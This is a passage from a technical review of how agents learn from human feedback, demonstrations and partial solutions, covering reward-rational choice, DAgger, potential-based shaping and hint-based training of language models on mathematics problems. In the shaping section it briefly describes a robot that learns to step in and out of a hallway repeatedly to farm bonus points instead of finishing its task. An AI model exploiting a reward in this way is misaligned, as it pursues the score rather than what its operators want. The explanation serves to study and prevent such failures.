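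With malicious advice, the method recovered 36.4 of the lost points. With good advice, it lowered performance by 17.2 points, leaving only about 3 of the original 20 points of benefit. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the benefit largely remains. The formula may explain the loss with good advice. Even a perfect rating of 1 raises trust from 0.5 to only 0.75 after one message, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time alone would reject even the best advice on a task with a single decision.

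## How does an agent work out what a person wants from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons?

Directions help an agent reach a goal it already has, but often the agent also has to find out what the person cares about, such as whether a household robot should hurry with the laundry or keep quiet near the bedrooms. Most people couldn't write this preference as a reward function, a rule that scores everything the robot might do, but they could steer the robot along a good route, push it off a bad one or say which of two runs they preferred. Researchers have usually studied these kinds of feedback separately, with different assumptions for each. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single way to interpret nearly all of them.

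### Feedback as a choice

They treat a person who gives feedback as choosing from a set of options, so the agent can learn from the options the person passed over as well as the one chosen. In a comparison, the agent can see both options, but in most other forms of feedback the set is implicit, and the agent's designer has to work out what it contains.

Each option also has to stand for some behaviour of the robot, because a reward function only scores behaviour. For example, a push on the robot's arm stands for the path that results from the push, which the reward function can score. Jeon and colleagues call this translation the *grounding* of an option.

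| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The behaviour shown |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | Those two behaviours |
| Approval | Approve or disapprove | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
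| Switching off | Press the button or leave it alone | The robot stays where it is, or carries on as planned |

The row for approval is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did compared with what they expected. Even when an engineer writes a reward function by hand, they choose it from several they might have written, so an agent can treat it as evidence about the goal instead of a definitive statement of it.

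Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between the sets with a robot crossing a small grid with a rug in it. The owner may care about keeping off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching a goal square. If the owner compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about whether the goal matters. It also doesn't learn this from a correction, because a push in the middle of the path leaves both ends where they were. It does learn this from a demonstration, because the owner could have shown a path that ended elsewhere.

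### The choice model

People don't always pick the option that suits them best. The choice model therefore makes better options more likely, without making the best one certain. Let r(c, w) be the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, if the person has wish w. The probability that this person chooses c is

P(c | w) = exp(β · r(c, w)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′, w)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by supposing that people's choices fall short of the best by some average amount and assuming as little as possible beyond that. A smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β.

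After seeing a choice, the agent updates its belief about the person's wish with Bayes' rule:

P(w | c) = P(c | w) · P(w) / Σ P(c | w′) · P(w′),

where P(w) is its belief beforehand and the sum runs over all the wishes it considers possible.

Suppose the laundry robot can go through the hallway, the kitchen or the garden. It doesn't know whether its owner wants speed or quiet, and considers the two equally likely. The routes have these rewards:

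| Route | If the owner wants speed | If the owner wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 2 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Garden | 0 | 2 |

With β = 1, an owner who wants speed would demonstrate the hallway with probability e² / (e² + e + 1), or 0.67. An owner who wants quiet would do so with probability 1 / (e² + e + 1), or 0.09. So when the owner steers the robot through the hallway, the robot's belief in "speed" rises from 0.5 to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09) = 0.88.

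If the owner only says that the hallway is better than the kitchen, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the belief rises to 0.73. The result differs from that of a demonstration because an owner who demonstrates the hallway has also turned down the garden, the favourite of anyone who wants quiet, and the comparison didn't include the garden. The results for other kinds of feedback are as follows.

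| What the owner does | Options the robot assumes | Belief in "speed" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the hallway | All three routes | 0.88 |
| Demonstrates the kitchen | All three routes | 0.50 |
| Prefers the hallway to the kitchen | Those two routes | 0.73 |
| Prefers the hallway to the garden | Those two routes | 0.88 |
| Pushes the robot from the kitchen route to the hallway | All three routes | 0.88 |
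| Gives the same push | Kitchen and hallway only | 0.73 |
| Approves of the hallway after expecting the kitchen | Those two routes | 0.73 |
| Switches the robot off as it enters the hallway | Stop there (worth 0 either way) or carry on | 0.19 |

A well-chosen comparison can therefore be as informative as a demonstration. A demonstration of the kitchen route is useless here because both kinds of owner would give it equally often.

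The two rows for the push describe the same action by the owner. The robot learns more if it assumes the owner could just as easily have pushed it towards the garden than if it assumes the owner chose only between the old path and the new one. Researchers have used both interpretations. Nobody observes the implicit set of options a person chooses from, so the designer may get it wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may then infer the wrong reward.

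The set of options a person chooses from can also grow. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets a person correct a robot by changing the scene around it as well as by moving the robot itself. An owner who pushes the robot's arm when they could have moved a vase out of the way has also chosen between two kinds of correction. Jeon and colleagues call this a "meta-choice" and suggest that agents could learn from it too. For example, someone who switches a robot off has decided that a correction wouldn't be enough.

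The result also depends on β. The hallway demonstration would raise the belief in "speed" to only 0.73 with β = 0.5, but to above 0.99 with β = 3. An agent that overestimates its owner's reliability therefore becomes too sure of its conclusions.

To combine several pieces of feedback, the agent multiplies their probabilities. If the owner demonstrates the hallway and later says it is better than the kitchen, the agent's belief in "speed" reaches 0.95. This assumes that, for any given wish, one piece of feedback doesn't influence the next.

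### What each kind of feedback can settle

If the person never makes a mistake, the choice model reduces to a set of inequalities. The chosen behaviour must have at least as much reward as every alternative, and the agent can discard any reward function that violates this. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used this version to study how much different kinds of feedback narrow the range of possible reward functions. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest range. Each demonstration yields many inequalities, while a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop yields one.

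With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the range of possible preferences most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. The laundry robot example shows why the order can change. If the owner always demonstrates the best route, through the hallway, no number of demonstrations will reveal whether the kitchen route is better than the garden route. A single comparison can reveal this, which will matter if the hallway is blocked.

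Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave part of the reward function undetermined. In a house where the fastest route is also the quietest, an owner who wants speed and an owner who wants quiet would give a robot the same feedback. To tell which the owner wants, the robot would need feedback from a house where the fastest and quietest routes differ.

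### Showing a task and doing it

An agent can interpret instructions in words the same way, by comparing what the speaker said with what they might have said instead. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have told it to stay still, so the robot can infer that the person meant something else. This inference works because speakers choose their words with a listener in mind.

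Demonstrators may do the same. A cook who is making dinner washes their hands after touching raw chicken, while a cook who is teaching makes sure that the learner sees it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher as someone who picks a demonstration j for a reward function R with probability

P(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α,

where P(R | j) is how strongly an observer would believe in R after watching j, and α describes how much the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations. The teacher thus prefers demonstrations that rule out other reward functions, even when they are not the most efficient way to do the task.

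In the first experiment, people moved through a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some did so for their own bonus. Others had to show a partner where the reward was, and they more often chose the path that made their destination clear early. The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Half of the 60 participants were told only to earn points. The rest were also told that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the points this person earned would be added to the participant's own bonus.

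People who were showing the task visited a greater variety of safe tiles than people who were only doing it. They also stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which everybody knew were safe. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the people only doing the task. The two groups earned about the same despite these detours. A standard algorithm for learning rewards from demonstrations, with no model of teaching, also inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the people who were showing.

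An observer who doesn't know that the demonstrator is teaching may think a loop across safe tiles is a mistake. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations get their special meaning from a shared understanding that the demonstrator wants to convey something.

A learner can mistake a teacher for someone just doing the task, or the reverse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone just walking somewhere takes the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

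Suppose the robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone on the pavement. A *literal* robot, which assumes that people simply do the task, now puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A *pedagogic* robot, which assumes that people are teaching, puts it at zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only going to the shops, grass may well be allowed, and the pedagogic robot has ruled that out. The literal robot is only less certain than it could have been if the person was teaching.

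Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. a teacher with a pedagogic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a person just doing the task with a literal robot
4. a person just doing the task with a pedagogic robot.

The proof takes three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with a literal robot. Second, teachers choose demonstrations to suit a literal robot, so with that robot they do at least as well as someone who is just doing the task. Third, the literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who is just doing the task, so that person does at least as well with it as with a pedagogic robot.

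Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the human demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and had them guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With the people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot, which in theory should have done better, but this difference was not statistically significant.

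Part of the reason is that people didn't all teach in the way the model assumes. The teaching model fit better than the model of simply doing the task for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot lost only about ten percentage points of accuracy and was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted their demonstrations better made no difference, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better but lead to worse inferences about what people want.

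A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach or just do the task therefore has good reason to build the literal robot. The evidence from people comes from one small experiment on a grid, but the proof doesn't depend on that experiment. Milli and Dragan suggest that researchers might do better to make robots that are easy to teach. The tile experiment supports this, because the standard algorithm benefited from teaching without having to recognize it as teaching.

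### Six types of feedback in ten simulated tasks

The robot in the laundry example had to choose between two wishes, but the reward function for a walking robot is usually a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers, so it is harder to predict which feedback will work. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks. Six tasks involved moving a simulated body, one pushing an object into place with a robot arm, and three driving on a road.

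The researchers first trained expert agents on the true reward. Programs then produced all the feedback from that reward or from the experts' behaviour:

- Ratings scored a stretch of up to 50 steps from 1 to 10.
- Comparisons picked the better of two such stretches.
- Demonstrations came from the best expert available.
- Corrections paired an agent's own attempt with an expert's better one.
- Descriptions, unlike state descriptions, put a value on a type of situation and action, such as "moves like these are worth this much".
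- Descriptive preferences picked the better of two such types.

Each dataset contained about 10,000 pieces of feedback of one type. A network learned a reward function from them, and a new agent trained on that reward alone.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Across the ten tasks | Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, and other types matched or beat comparisons |
| Swimmer | Demonstrations did best, but agents fell well short of training on the true reward |
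| Ant, a four-legged walker | Agents fell well short, although the learned rewards followed the true one closely |
| Humanoid | Agents came close to the experts, even with a reward learned from demonstrations that followed the true one poorly |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | All six types combined did as well as the best single type |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | All six types combined did no better than the average single type |

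Descriptions probably did so well largely because the feedback was simulated. The program grouped similar moments and attached the average true reward to each group, so the network received thousands of fairly exact values. No person could supply these, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. A rating, which sums up as many as 50 steps in a whole number from 1 to 10, is much closer to what a person might give.

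The demonstrations and the corrections used the same expert behaviour. The network learned to rank it above random behaviour for a demonstration, and above the agent's own attempt for a correction. That was the only difference between them, so it accounts for any difference in their results. The experiment didn't compare demonstrations with the full set of options that Jeon and colleagues give for them, so it may understate what a learner could get from a demonstration.

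The researchers also added errors to the feedback. Descriptions were affected least, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate. A moderate number of errors sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors mostly reversed the ranking of pairs that were nearly equal in quality, which made the network rely on the clearer cases.

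Combining the types of feedback did not reliably improve performance. The researchers trained a separate reward network for each type and averaged the six predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain ones, so a poor network affected every combined prediction. In a preliminary trial on the two-legged runner, though, every pair that excluded corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either of its types alone.

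Some of the same researchers later took a different approach in *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which fits one reward function to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. Each type of feedback has its own choice model, and the method multiplies the resulting probabilities, as in the laundry example. This avoids having to put separate reward functions on a common scale. In the model for stops, for instance, a person becomes more likely to press the stop button as the agent's mistakes add up, and recent mistakes can count for more than old ones.

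Baur and colleagues report that this joint method outperformed learning from any single type of feedback and produced agents that coped better with changes to their environment. They attribute the gain to each type leaving out different information. A demonstration shows only what an expert would do, and a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. The experiments again used simulated feedback, so they don't show how well the method would work with people whose choices don't fit its models.

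### Goals that people leave unstated

An agent can infer a few of a person's unstated wishes from the state in which it finds the world. If a carpet lies across the shortest path and shows no sign of wear, people have probably been walking round it. Jeon and colleagues treat the unworn carpet as a choice too, because people could have put the room in many other states.

Other wishes leave no such trace. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the city's metro and expects to walk across the river and through the centre. They may be looking forward to both, but they don't say so because they think every route includes them. An agent that knows about the metro could send them that way, and they would miss both.

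The tourist decided what to say by considering only the routes they thought existed, which didn't include the metro. The agent would therefore be wrong to treat their silence about the river as evidence that they don't care about it.

Tulli and colleagues look for such wishes among *bottlenecks*, which are states that every possible route to the goal passes through. A bottleneck in the person's picture of the world may be an unstated subgoal, even if the agent could avoid it. The agent doesn't know the person's picture exactly, so it starts with a set of possible ones and proceeds as follows:

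1. It finds the bottlenecks in each picture. To test a state, it sets a large penalty for passing through it and a small reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still comes out ahead, there is a way round, and the state is not a bottleneck.
2. It collects all the bottlenecks as candidate subgoals and works out which of them it could visit in a single trip.
3. If one plan covers every candidate, it carries out that plan without asking anything.
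4. Otherwise it asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Did you want to cross the river?". It begins with the candidates it can't reach at all.
5. It stops asking when one plan covers every candidate that the person hasn't ruled out, or when it finds that no plan can give the person everything they want.

The agent asks about the unreachable candidates first because it can't avoid asking about them. If the bridge is closed and the tourist wants to cross the river, the agent has to tell them that no suitable plan exists. If the tourist doesn't mind not crossing, the agent can drop the river from the list. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the expected number of questions.

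They tested the method in four kinds of simulated grid and compared it with an agent that asked about every candidate. On grids of 16 squares, the method reduced the average number of questions by 22% to 41%, from around four to between two and three. On grids of 64 squares, it needed about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6, except in a layout of four connected rooms, where both agents needed about 3.2. Part of the calculation took more than five minutes on these larger grids, so the exact method would be slow for a real city.

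No people took part, and the simulated user always answered correctly. Tulli and colleagues argue that people can recognize a state they want even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand, which seems reasonable for a river crossing. The method also penalizes questions far more than detours. If the agent can cross the river, it will take the tourist that way without asking, even if the tourist would have preferred the metro had they known about it. The researchers intend to test whether people would accept more questions to get a more efficient plan.

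## How do demonstrations and partial solutions teach an agent tasks it cannot yet do?

A household robot can know exactly what its owner wants and still lack the skill to do it. A demonstration is evidence of what the owner wants, as the previous section explained, but it can also help the robot learn the skill, because it records what to do in each situation along the way.

### Copying a demonstration

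The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. The owner steers the robot from the couch to the kitchen several times, and the robot stores each situation and the action the owner took there. A learning algorithm then adjusts the task policy π until it predicts those actions well. This method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each example as independent of the others, as in labelling photographs.

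A robot's situations don't stand alone, because each action affects what comes next. Suppose the trained policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrations cover. One wrong turn can take the robot into a corridor where the owner never went, and since its training included nothing similar, it may go on making mistakes there. In the worst case it never recovers. The first mistake can come at any of the task's T steps, with a probability of at most ε each time, and it can spoil up to T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

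T × ε × T = εT².

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, or every step of the task. The true figure is lower, because a late mistake leaves fewer steps to get wrong. A robot that never recovered from its first mistake would get about 37 of its 100 steps wrong on average. But as long as mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem with DAgger, an algorithm they introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger asks the helper for the right action in situations that the learner itself reaches:

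1. The robot trains a first policy on the owner's demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task, with the owner choosing the action at some steps and the current policy at the others.
3. The owner says what they would have done in each situation that came up.
4. The robot adds these answers to all its earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that most reinforcement learning methods fit only newly collected data, while DAgger trains a policy to do well on all the data collected so far.

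If the final policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches by itself, it makes εT mistakes on average, or one in the example. Suppose a competent helper who took over after any single mistake would need at most u extra steps to recover. The mistakes then add at most uεT steps on average, or 5 steps if u is 5.

The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the robot down the stairs, u is as large as the length of the whole task, and the bound goes back to εT². ε is also measured over a wider range of situations than before, so the robot needs a policy flexible enough to agree with its owner in all of them.

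In the original experiments, DAgger learned to steer a car in a racing game from a human player and to play Super Mario Bros. from a near-optimal planning program. It beat earlier methods on both games. It also requires more work from the helper, who has to be available every round and name the right action in situations they would never have got into themselves.

### Turning a subgoal into a reward

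A helper who can't name every action may still be able to name a subgoal, such as reaching the hallway on the way to the kitchen. In reinforcement learning, a designer can turn that subgoal into a reward. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for finding the rice cooker, which ends the task, and nothing before that. Points earned n steps from now are multiplied by γⁿ, with γ = 0.99, so later points count for less. If the robot explores at random, it may never find the cooker or earn a point. An obvious remedy is to give it 1 point whenever it enters the hallway.

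With that bonus, the robot's best policy is no longer to find the cooker. It can step in and out of the hallway repeatedly, earning a point every second step. Counted from the first entry, this is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50 points.

Giving the bonus only once stops the loop but can still change the best route. If the cooker is 10 steps away across the terrace, that route is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰ = 9.04 points. A route of 15 steps that enters the hallway at step 5 is worth 8.60 points for the cooker plus 0.95 for the bonus, or 9.55 in total, so the robot would learn the detour.

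*Potential-based shaping* avoids both problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to success. Each move from s to s′ then earns, in addition to the ordinary reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the table, Φ is 0 in the living room, 1 in the hallway, 2 in the kitchen and 0 once the task is over.

| Move | Plain bonus | Shaping reward |
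|---|---|---|
| Living room to hallway | +1 | +0.99 |
| Hallway back to living room | 0 | −1 |
| Staying in the hallway | 0 | −0.01 |
| Hallway to kitchen | 0 | +0.98 |
| Ending the task in the kitchen | 0 | −2 |

Stepping into the hallway and out again now earns 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. The same cancellation happens on any route, because each potential enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

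[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Since the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. The potential must end at 0. If it stayed at 2 when the robot declared the task finished, the robot could gain extra reward by giving up in the kitchen without the cooker.

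The robot benefits because it gets its first reward at the hallway, long before it finds the cooker. But shaping doesn't guarantee faster learning. If a designer gave the cellar a high potential, the robot would go there first and need a lot of experience to learn that the cellar leads nowhere. Shaping also doesn't help an agent that never reaches the first subgoal.

### Problems a language model always fails

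Developers often train language models on mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. Usually nobody has defined subgoals for these problems, so the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each attempt with the group's average:

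Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G,

where Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. The number Aᵢ, called the *advantage*, takes the place of R in the learning rule from the first section. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 7/8 and that of each wrong attempt is −1/8, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

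A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of at least one success in eight attempts. If a hint raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 83% (1 − 0.8⁸). *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason why a hint can help so much. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time, it completes all five about 0.1% of the time. If a hint supplies the first four steps, the model has only one left and succeeds 25% of the time.

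Training sets often include problems the model cannot yet solve. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved fewer than half the problems in one standard collection even with 32 attempts at each. Adding easier problems to the training set made the model worse at hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, it solved them in 13.6% of attempts. This fell to 8.2% with 256 easy problems mixed in, and to 2.2% with 1,000. Training tended to improve the model on problems it could already solve, which slowed its progress on the rest.

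### Starting from part of a solution

A partial solution puts the model in a situation an expert reached and lets it continue by itself. In DAgger, the learner reaches the situation itself and the expert supplies the action.

| | The expert chooses the action | The agent chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **In situations the expert reached** | Copying demonstrations | Partial solutions |
| **In situations the agent reached** | DAgger | Reinforcement learning without help |

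Four methods from 2025 and 2026 use solutions in this way, but they differ in how much they reveal and when.

POPE looks for the shortest opening of a solution that lets the model succeed at least once. The solution can come from a person or another reliable source. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this opening. Before training, the model had failed each problem 128 times in a row.

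*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds the first half of a solution to each hard problem, and later only the first quarter. The solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model.

BREAD shows the model the start of an expert's solution only after all the model's attempts have failed. It first shows half of the solution, then shows more if every new attempt fails and less if every one succeeds. The expert can be a person or a stronger model.

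*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opening with three tiers of hints, which DeepSeek-R1 writes from a reference solution. The first tier names the concept needed, the second outlines a plan, and the third gives a concrete step of the calculation. The model gets the hints piece by piece until it finds a correct answer, which replaces one of the failed attempts in the group.

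| Method | When the hint goes away | Test score without hints | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Never, but half the training problems have no hint | 53.1% on AIME 2025 | 49.6% after training on the same problems without hints |
| QuestA | Shortened after 100 of 2,000 training steps, never removed | 62.3% on AIME 2025 | 49.5% before the training |
| BREAD | As soon as one unaided attempt succeeds | 64.7% on NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5% after training without hints |
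| Scaf-GRPO | As soon as one unaided attempt succeeds; no hints in the first 15% of training | 50.9% on average over seven benchmarks | 45.2% after training without hints |

The scores come from four different models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show which method is best. QuestA's gain also can't be compared with the others, because it includes whatever the model would have learned from the extra training without hints.

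AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year, so POPE's gain there is one more problem solved per attempt. Scaf-GRPO's most prominent result, a 44% relative improvement on AIME 2024, is a rise from 9 problems solved to 13, with one attempt at each. Its average over seven benchmarks is better evidence, although the researchers reported the best version of the model from each training run, which tends to inflate the results.

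Hints helped most on problems the model could rarely solve without them. When POPE's training mix included 1,000 easy problems, hints barely raised the AIME 2025 score, from 61.9% to 62.0%. They raised the score on HMMT, a harder competition, from 37.0% to 40.5%, and on the hard training problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. Qu and colleagues also compare a score of 58% on AIME with 48% for the original model, but the same mix without hints reached 57.2%, so nearly all of that gain came from adding easy problems.

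### Why not copy the whole solution?

One reason to show a model only the beginning of an expert's solution is that training it to copy the whole solution can make it worse. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to copy full solutions, its success rate on the hard problems was 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning without any hints. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% before training to 33.9%. They attribute this to a difference in style, because people's written solutions leave out much of the trial and error that these models use to reach an answer.

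Zhang, Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with solutions from stronger models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 25.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before it copied 1,000 detailed solutions and 17.7% afterwards. After copying longer solutions to the same kind of problem, it scored 12.1%. Much of the stronger models' reasoning lay outside the common ground described earlier. The small model could still use part of that reasoning as a hint, because it could write the next steps in its own way.

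Copying does sometimes work, though. On MATH, an easier benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model that copied complete solutions and then trained with GRPO scored 84.6%, slightly more than BREAD's 84.3%. On NuminaMath-CoT, the same approach scored only 53.7%, while BREAD scored 64.7%. Copying seems to work when the solutions are simple enough for the model to reproduce.

Even as hints, fuller solutions aren't necessarily better. Scaf-GRPO's average score fell from 50.9% to 48.4% when the model received only the most concrete kind of hint, and to 47.7% when it received each hint all at once. Giving hints from the start of training lowered the average to about 46%, erasing most of the benefit. Many early failures came from unfamiliar answer formats and similar difficulties that the model could overcome alone.

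In *self-distillation*, a copy of the model that sees extra information teaches a copy that doesn't. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes that giving the teacher more detailed information doesn't necessarily produce a better student. *PreSO* (2026) found a similar pattern when one such method became unstable during training. The method's average score fell from 39.0% to 21.2% with full solutions, and from 38.8% to 26.2% with short hints written by GPT-5.5.

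### What remains when the hint is gone

Practice with a hint can help a model solve problems without one, even though it doesn't teach the model to write the hint, if the model can occasionally come up with the hint by itself, as Li and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, and a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the problem from there. Alone, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If practice with the hint makes it reliable at finishing, it will succeed alone about once in 100 attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains a success about 8% of the time, which is often enough for ordinary training to improve the model further.

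Qu and colleagues suggest that transfer also depends on how models reason. A model often goes back and reworks the steps it was given, so it gets practice in situations close to the start of the problem. To test this, they told a model to continue from the partial solution without repeating or referring to any of it. During training, this model solved more problems with the partial solution than one given the usual instruction, but it did worse without it. Its unaided solutions also used fewer of the partial solution's ideas.

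A model can get better at using hints without getting much better at the task. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that models trained with QuestA did far worse on their training problems without the hints. The researchers attribute this to the model having hints in training but not in use.

Some drop is expected when hints are removed, because a hint makes any problem easier. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), removing people's hints from 40 puzzles lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. A better test of whether the training worked is to compare models trained with and without hints when neither has one, and POPE, BREAD and Scaf-GRPO all beat training without hints on that test. QuestA's drop does show that much of what its models could do with a hint did not carry over to working without one. Li and colleagues tried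 a final stage of training without hints, but it brought no further gain.

More recent methods try to reduce this dependence in different ways:

- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to write hints in response to the first model's mistakes. It learns to favour hints whose benefit is likely to carry over to the problem without a hint.
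- *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with a round of training without hints and then reveals the solution in stages, only for problems the model hasn't solved. The model's unaided attempts remain the main basis for learning.
- *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adapts the length of the opening. It cites earlier findings that models learn most from a problem when about half their attempts succeed, so a hint can also give away too much.

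*Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that even an effective hint can train a model to solve hinted problems while making it worse at unhinted ones, so a high success rate during training is weak evidence that a hint is good.

### Learning from a flawed demonstrator

The demonstrations and solutions so far have been correct, but real helpers make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) studied what an agent can learn from a flawed helper, in this case a language model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote short programs that played simple grid-world games, and their runs served as the demonstrations. When a program failed, a person described the problem to the model and asked it to try again, which took about six requests for the hardest game.

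The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Kadkol and Wong compared two ways of using demonstrations to give these estimates a head start.

In the direct method, the learner trains on the actions in successful demonstrations. At first, it acts much like the demonstrator and makes similar mistakes.

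In the other method, *value warmstart*, the learner first clones the demonstrator and records how well the clone does from each situation. It learns a value V(s) from these results, including failed runs, which show which situations to avoid. It then sets Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action, so it starts with no preference among actions but can already tell promising situations from poor ones. Much like the potential Φ in shaping, V(s) draws the learner towards good situations without specifying how to reach them, and experience can correct it later.

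The main test was a game in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The agent receives a reward only at the end. Kadkol and Wong took a flawless program that the model had written and replaced one or two of its skills with random actions.

Without help, the learner scored close to zero throughout. With value warmstart, it reached about 0.9 within half a million steps for most demonstrators with a single flaw. A demonstrator that moved at random instead of walking to the door scored about 0.56, and the learner overtook it. Learning was slowest when the demonstrator couldn't find the box and scored only 0.2, but the learner still came close to 0.9 by the end. When the demonstrator had the worst pair of flaws, the learner levelled off at around 0.6.

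The direct method started well, then fell to near zero between half a million and one million steps. By two million steps it had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 for the single flaws. Learners in both methods also followed the demonstrator's program on a quarter of their steps at first and 2.5% later. The gap between the two methods is therefore probably due to their different starting points, but the gap between either method and the unaided learner reflects both kinds of help.

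Random actions are also a mild flaw, because an agent that acts at random in front of a door will soon open it by chance. The demonstrators with random actions at the key or the door still scored about 0.88. A demonstrator that is consistently wrong may do more harm. In a separate experiment on the same game, Kadkol and Wong hand-wrote a program that couldn't put its subgoals in the right order, to imitate the poorer programs the language model had produced. A learner that used the direct method with this program levelled off at about 0.1. They tested value warmstart only with the random flaws, so it may work less well with a demonstrator that makes the same mistake every time.

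## How can different forms of help be compared on one scale?

A robot that can't find the rice cooker could ask its owner which room the cooker is in, or ask for a hint or a demonstration of the route. To choose before it hears any answer, the robot needs one measure that applies to all three. The most direct measure is how much the help would improve the task's result. Much of the research on robots instead measures how much the robot would learn, and the two measures can rank the same requests in opposite orders.

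### What an answer is worth

The *value of help* is the outcome the agent expects if it hears the answer before acting, minus the outcome it expects if it acts now, minus the cost of asking:

V = E_m[max_a E(u | a, m)] − max_a E(u | a) − c.

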